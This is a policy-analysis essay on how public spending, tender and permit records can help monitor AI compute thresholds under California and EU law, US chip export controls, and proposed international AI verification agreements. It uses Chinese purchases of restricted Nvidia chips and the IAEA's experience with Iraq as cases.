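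A forecaster can use spending as a ceiling by checking whether the highest credible estimate would cover the cost of a given system. The top of the range for Chinese state spending between 2018 and 2023, $38.3 billion a year, is slightly more than the estimated cost of Colossus 2. A government spending that much would have needed its entire AI budget for a year to build one such site, and at the bottom of the range it would have needed six years. The test doesn't cover state-owned companies, whose spending the range leaves out, or 2026 budgets, which are probably much larger.

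The ceiling is much looser for a single frontier-level training run than for the largest data centres. OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the leading American developers together probably used less than half. Thousands of others own or use the rest, and some of them could rent 37,000 H100s for three months without appearing on any list of large buyers.

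## Using public spending data to monitor compliance

A developer could rent 37,000 H100s for three months and reach the 10^26-operation threshold in California's AI law without the rental showing clearly in any spending record. Regulators mostly rely on developers to report how much compute they use, so public records are useful mainly for deciding whom to question or inspect.

### What the rules cover

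California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Company accounts usually show whether a developer meets the revenue test, and anyone can check whether a framework is on a company's website. The compute test is much harder to check from outside. Public estimates of training compute for Anthropic's models were typically too high, so a regulator who relied on them could have wrongly suspected that models under the threshold exceeded it.

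The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. By the earlier arithmetic, 10^25 operations takes about 3,700 H100s running for 90 days, or roughly $24 million of rented computing. A contract of that size would not show how much of the computing went into one training run. Outside evidence can still play a role, because a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission when it suspects that a model meets the conditions. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer.

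Public records are better suited to monitoring export controls, because these controls apply to sales. The United States restricts which AI chips companies can sell to China and keeps a blacklist, the Entity List, of organisations that rarely get licences. The rules change often. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the Commerce Department reviews licence applications for some chips, and the government began to allow exports of Nvidia's H200 case by case. Whether a purchase breaks the rules can therefore depend on the chip, the buyer, the date and the licence, and a tender notice often gives the first three.

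Public records would reveal less about compliance with the limits politicians have proposed for advanced AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Permits and satellite images could show that a company was still building large data centres during a pause, but not whether one of its models had a forbidden trait.

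Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A government's budget would show whether it was paying anyone to carry out the independent checks, but spending records can't show whether people oversee an AI system.

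### Restricted chips in Chinese tenders

Journalists have repeatedly found purchases of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese procurement notices. *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers* (Baptista, Potkin and Cherney, 2024), a Reuters review of hundreds of tender documents, found that 10 Chinese organisations obtained such chips after the United States tightened its controls in November 2023. They included the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a state-run aviation research centre. The chips came inside servers from 11 little-known Chinese retailers. Each tender was worth between about $10,000 and $259,000, and each purchase involved at most several dozen banned chips.

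Nvidia replied that the products had been widely available before the restrictions and were a "negligible fraction" of worldwide sales. Dell found no evidence that it had shipped the listed configurations to those buyers. The Commerce Department told Reuters it would investigate credible allegations. The reporters could not rule out that the retailers had sold old stock, because a tender shows when a chip was sold in China, not when it arrived there.

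Baptista (2026) reported in March that four Chinese universities had bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips over the previous year. Old stock could also explain some of these sales, since two of the purchase notices listed Nvidia's A100, which Nvidia could sell to China until 2022. Old stock doesn't explain the H200s, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024, when American controls already covered chips that powerful.

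In November, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) described a purchase of two H200s by Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the American blacklist since 2001. The university paid 874,700 yuan ($123,000), according to a notice on its website. Someone may have smuggled the chips into China, or a licensed Chinese buyer may have resold them. Either way, someone probably broke American rules.

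The same university rented more chips than it bought. In January its cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, at about 441,000 yuan per contract. If the servers were available around the clock, that is about 11 yuan ($1.50) per chip-hour, close to the 10 yuan for H800s in another notice. Restricted chips do not seem to have been expensive to rent. The records contain little information about where the rented servers were or how the suppliers got the chips, so it is harder to tell whether a rental involved a breach.

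The six outright purchases that Baptista itemises add up to 20 restricted chips, for about $470,000. Even 20 H100s would take about 45 years to reach the EU's compute threshold, and most of these chips are slower. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of AI technology to China, more than 5,000 times as much by value. The indictment does not name Super Micro, which says it was a victim. The tenders are good evidence that restricted chips reach military-linked buyers, but they are almost no help in estimating how many.

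Some notices don't specify the exact product. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) found a June award for Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers. The notice gave the quantity as "one batch" and didn't show whether the cards were the restricted version or the one Nvidia makes for China. The price of 148,500 yuan ($22,000) suggests only a handful of machines. The version matters for how the cards entered China, but not for whether the centre was allowed to have them, because it is on the US blacklist.

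Larger numbers come from records that officials and companies create before any chip changes hands. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* describes a 2025 Bloomberg investigation of Chinese investment approvals, tenders and company filings, which found plans for about 115,000 restricted chips. American officials estimated that only about 25,000 such chips had reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) covers export licences, marked "Approved, not shipped", that a House committee released in November. Treating either figure as a count of chips in China would be the same mistake as treating an umbrella contract's ceiling as money spent.

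These findings have produced little visible enforcement. The Commerce Department did not respond to Reuters in either 2026 case, and Nvidia did not respond in November. Two senators who urged a pause in licences in March cited the smuggling indictments, not the tenders. By December Congress was considering tighter limits on chip sales, but Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links the effort to a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive. Investigators rarely discuss open cases, so they may still be using the tenders.

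### What a flag is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator uses only public records to screen 20,000 sites for breaches of a rule. One site in 200 breaks the rule. The regulator catches 15% of the breaches, roughly the share of AI supercomputer capacity that Pilz and colleagues found, and wrongly flags 2% of the compliant sites.

| | Breaking the rule | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
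| Flagged | 15 | 398 | 413 |
| Not flagged | 85 | 19,502 | 19,587 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

Only 15 of the 413 flagged sites, about 4%, break the rule, so a regulator who fined every flagged site would punish 398 innocent ones. Not being flagged is also weak evidence of compliance, since 0.43% of unflagged sites (85 of 19,587) break the rule, compared with 0.50% of all sites.

The flags are still useful for choosing where to inspect. Inspectors who visited all 413 flagged sites would find 15 breaches, while the same number of random visits would find about two. If the regulator could make only 30 visits, a second indicator would help. Suppose satellite images look suspicious at 60% of the sites in breach and 5% of the compliant ones. About 29 of the flagged sites would then have suspicious images, and 9 of those, nearly a third, would be in breach.

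This improvement depends on the two indicators having unrelated errors, which is unlikely if analysts buy images only of sites they first read about in the news.

Better screening mainly requires fewer false flags. In this example, half the flags would be real only if the share of compliant sites wrongly flagged fell from one in 50 to about one in 1,300. Rare breaches are also harder to screen for. If only one site in 2,000 broke the rule and one in 50 compliant sites were still wrongly flagged, fewer than 1 in 250 flags would be real.

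The regulator should also visit some unflagged sites at random, because 85 of the 100 breaches are at those sites. A thousand such visits would find only about four breaches, which is an inefficient use of inspectors' time. But without random visits, the regulator could not learn that the records reveal only 15% of breaches.

### Nuclear inspectors and Iraq's aluminium tubes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has long combined purchase records with inspections. Until the 1990s it concentrated on the material and sites that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium. One of Iraq's methods used calutrons, a type of magnetic separator developed in the 1940s. Export officials were not looking for calutrons, and Iraq could make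 many of the parts itself, so a search of trade records for modern enrichment equipment would have missed this method.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which states report exports of specialised nuclear equipment and give inspectors access to more places. After investigators exposed the black-market supply network of the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan in 2004, the agency set up a unit to analyse nuclear trade. Some companies now tell the agency about suspicious enquiries from buyers, including ones that never lead to a sale and so never appear in customs data.

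Accurate procurement data can lead to a wrong conclusion, as it did with Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes. Around 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength tubes, and officials intercepted a shipment in Jordan. Exporters needed permission to sell such tubes because engineers can build enrichment centrifuges from tubes of that alloy. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges. Specialists at the US Department of Energy, who knew the most about centrifuges, had the same evidence of the purchases but thought Iraq probably wanted the tubes for something else.

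The inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and gathered evidence that the analysts could not, interviewing engineers and collecting design documents, purchase records and samples. Iraq had used the same kind of tube for artillery rockets since the 1980s. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, told the UN Security Council that the tubes were not likely to be for centrifuges. The United States and its allies still invaded less than two weeks later, and the American team that searched Iraq afterwards also concluded that rockets best explained the purchases.

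AI chips are a harder case because an H100 has many plausible uses, while the tubes had two. Enrichment also leaves uranium particles that inspectors can find on surfaces years later, but the chips themselves keep no lasting trace of a finished training run. Inspectors who arrived afterwards would need the operator's logs or a monitoring device that had been running at the time.

### How an indicator weakens

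Goodhart's law holds roughly that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control. Chinese universities could publish their purchases of restricted chips because, as Baptista and colleagues note, buying them is not illegal in China. American law punishes the exporters and smugglers, who don't write the purchase notices. If an international agreement bound the universities, their purchasing staff would have a strong reason to describe purchases vaguely or not publish them.

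Some of this has probably happened already, because Chinese authorities restricted foreign access to several kinds of records after American researchers used them to study military links. But Pilz and colleagues think that although Chinese owners may have become more secretive about their AI supercomputers, this has not affected the share their dataset covers.

In the screening example, suppose the share of breaches detectable from records falls from 15% to 5% while honest sites go on publishing as before. The regulator still flags about 400 sites, but only about 1% of them are in breach, so nearly all the inspections burden innocent sites. The regulator also finds fewer breaches and may conclude that compliance has improved.

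Records that people need for other reasons should lose reliability more slowly once regulators use them to monitor compliance. A data centre's owner can't easily do without an electricity connection or an air quality permit, and a listed company that misstates its costs risks prosecution under securities law. Contract descriptions, by contrast, are easy to change. A regulator can also slow this decline by using flags only to choose inspections and never treating a clean record as grounds for exemption.

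### Proposals for checking international agreements

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using open sources mainly to identify suspect sites, which inspectors would then visit. News reports and social media posts could reveal the construction of hidden data centres, and infrared satellite images could help confirm them. The paper also suggests checking facilities during construction to make sure that no hidden room could hold undeclared chips. It acknowledges that detection is getting harder because developers can spread training over many smaller clusters. Satellite images and permits would then be less useful, because a small cluster is harder to tell from an ordinary data centre.

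*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies more on information that governments hand over. A central technical body would receive declarations, registers, monitoring data and inspection results. Members' intelligence services would supplement its work with satellite imagery and intercepted signals. The draft would bar members from obstructing each other's satellites and sensors, using language borrowed from arms control treaties. Public spending records would at most add to what the intelligence services collect.

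Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work through three example policy goals and find that many of the technical methods they would prefer are not ready, but that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace them. The proposals therefore agree that someone has to inspect sites in person, but differ in how much evidence they expect beforehand. If a government refused inspections, other governments would have only open sources and intelligence to rely on.

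A chip register could fill part of the gap between the two. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills that US senators may add to the annual defence policy bill, would require a way to check where advanced chips are, through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). A working register would show how a chip got to its buyer, which Chinese tenders do not, but it would not show what the buyer did with it.

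Applicants' declarations also need checking. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* summarises a New York Times investigation of two companies that the United States had approved to buy H200 chips. Reporters found empty offices at the companies' addresses, and some of the executives had links to firms under American sanctions. This public evidence exposed weaknesses in an official process that had relied on what applicants declared.

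### Early warning or false comfort

Open data can reveal purchases quickly. The H200 purchase at Northwestern Polytechnical became international news three weeks after the date on the notice, without a treaty, a warrant or anyone's permission. Planning records can give warning before chips arrive. Local governments in Xinjiang and nearby Qinghai approved 39 data centre projects in late 2024, and by June 2025 only about seven were under construction or had won tenders for computing services. But the earliest records were the least reliable, since the plans called for more than four times as many restricted chips as American officials thought had reached China.

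In a letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2026) describes a case in which a lack of public evidence gave false comfort. Nvidia gave the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek standard technical support because, the committee wrote, "Nothing in the public record flagged it as a military contractor." An October 2025 report by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, later cited Chinese military procurement records as evidence of DeepSeek's military ties. The committee wants tighter controls, so it has reason to choose alarming cases. The example would also be weaker evidence against relying on open data if the records had been available when Nvidia gave the support and nobody had searched for them.

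Open data give useful early warning of a gigawatt data centre, which is hard to hide, but the compute thresholds now in law can be crossed with far less power. At about 1,500 watts per chip, the 3,700 H100s that could cross the EU's threshold in 90 days need less than 6 megawatts, and the 37,000 that could cross California's need about 55. Epoch AI's list of large sites covers few sites below 100 megawatts, and a developer could rent either number of chips inside a much bigger building that is already on the list.
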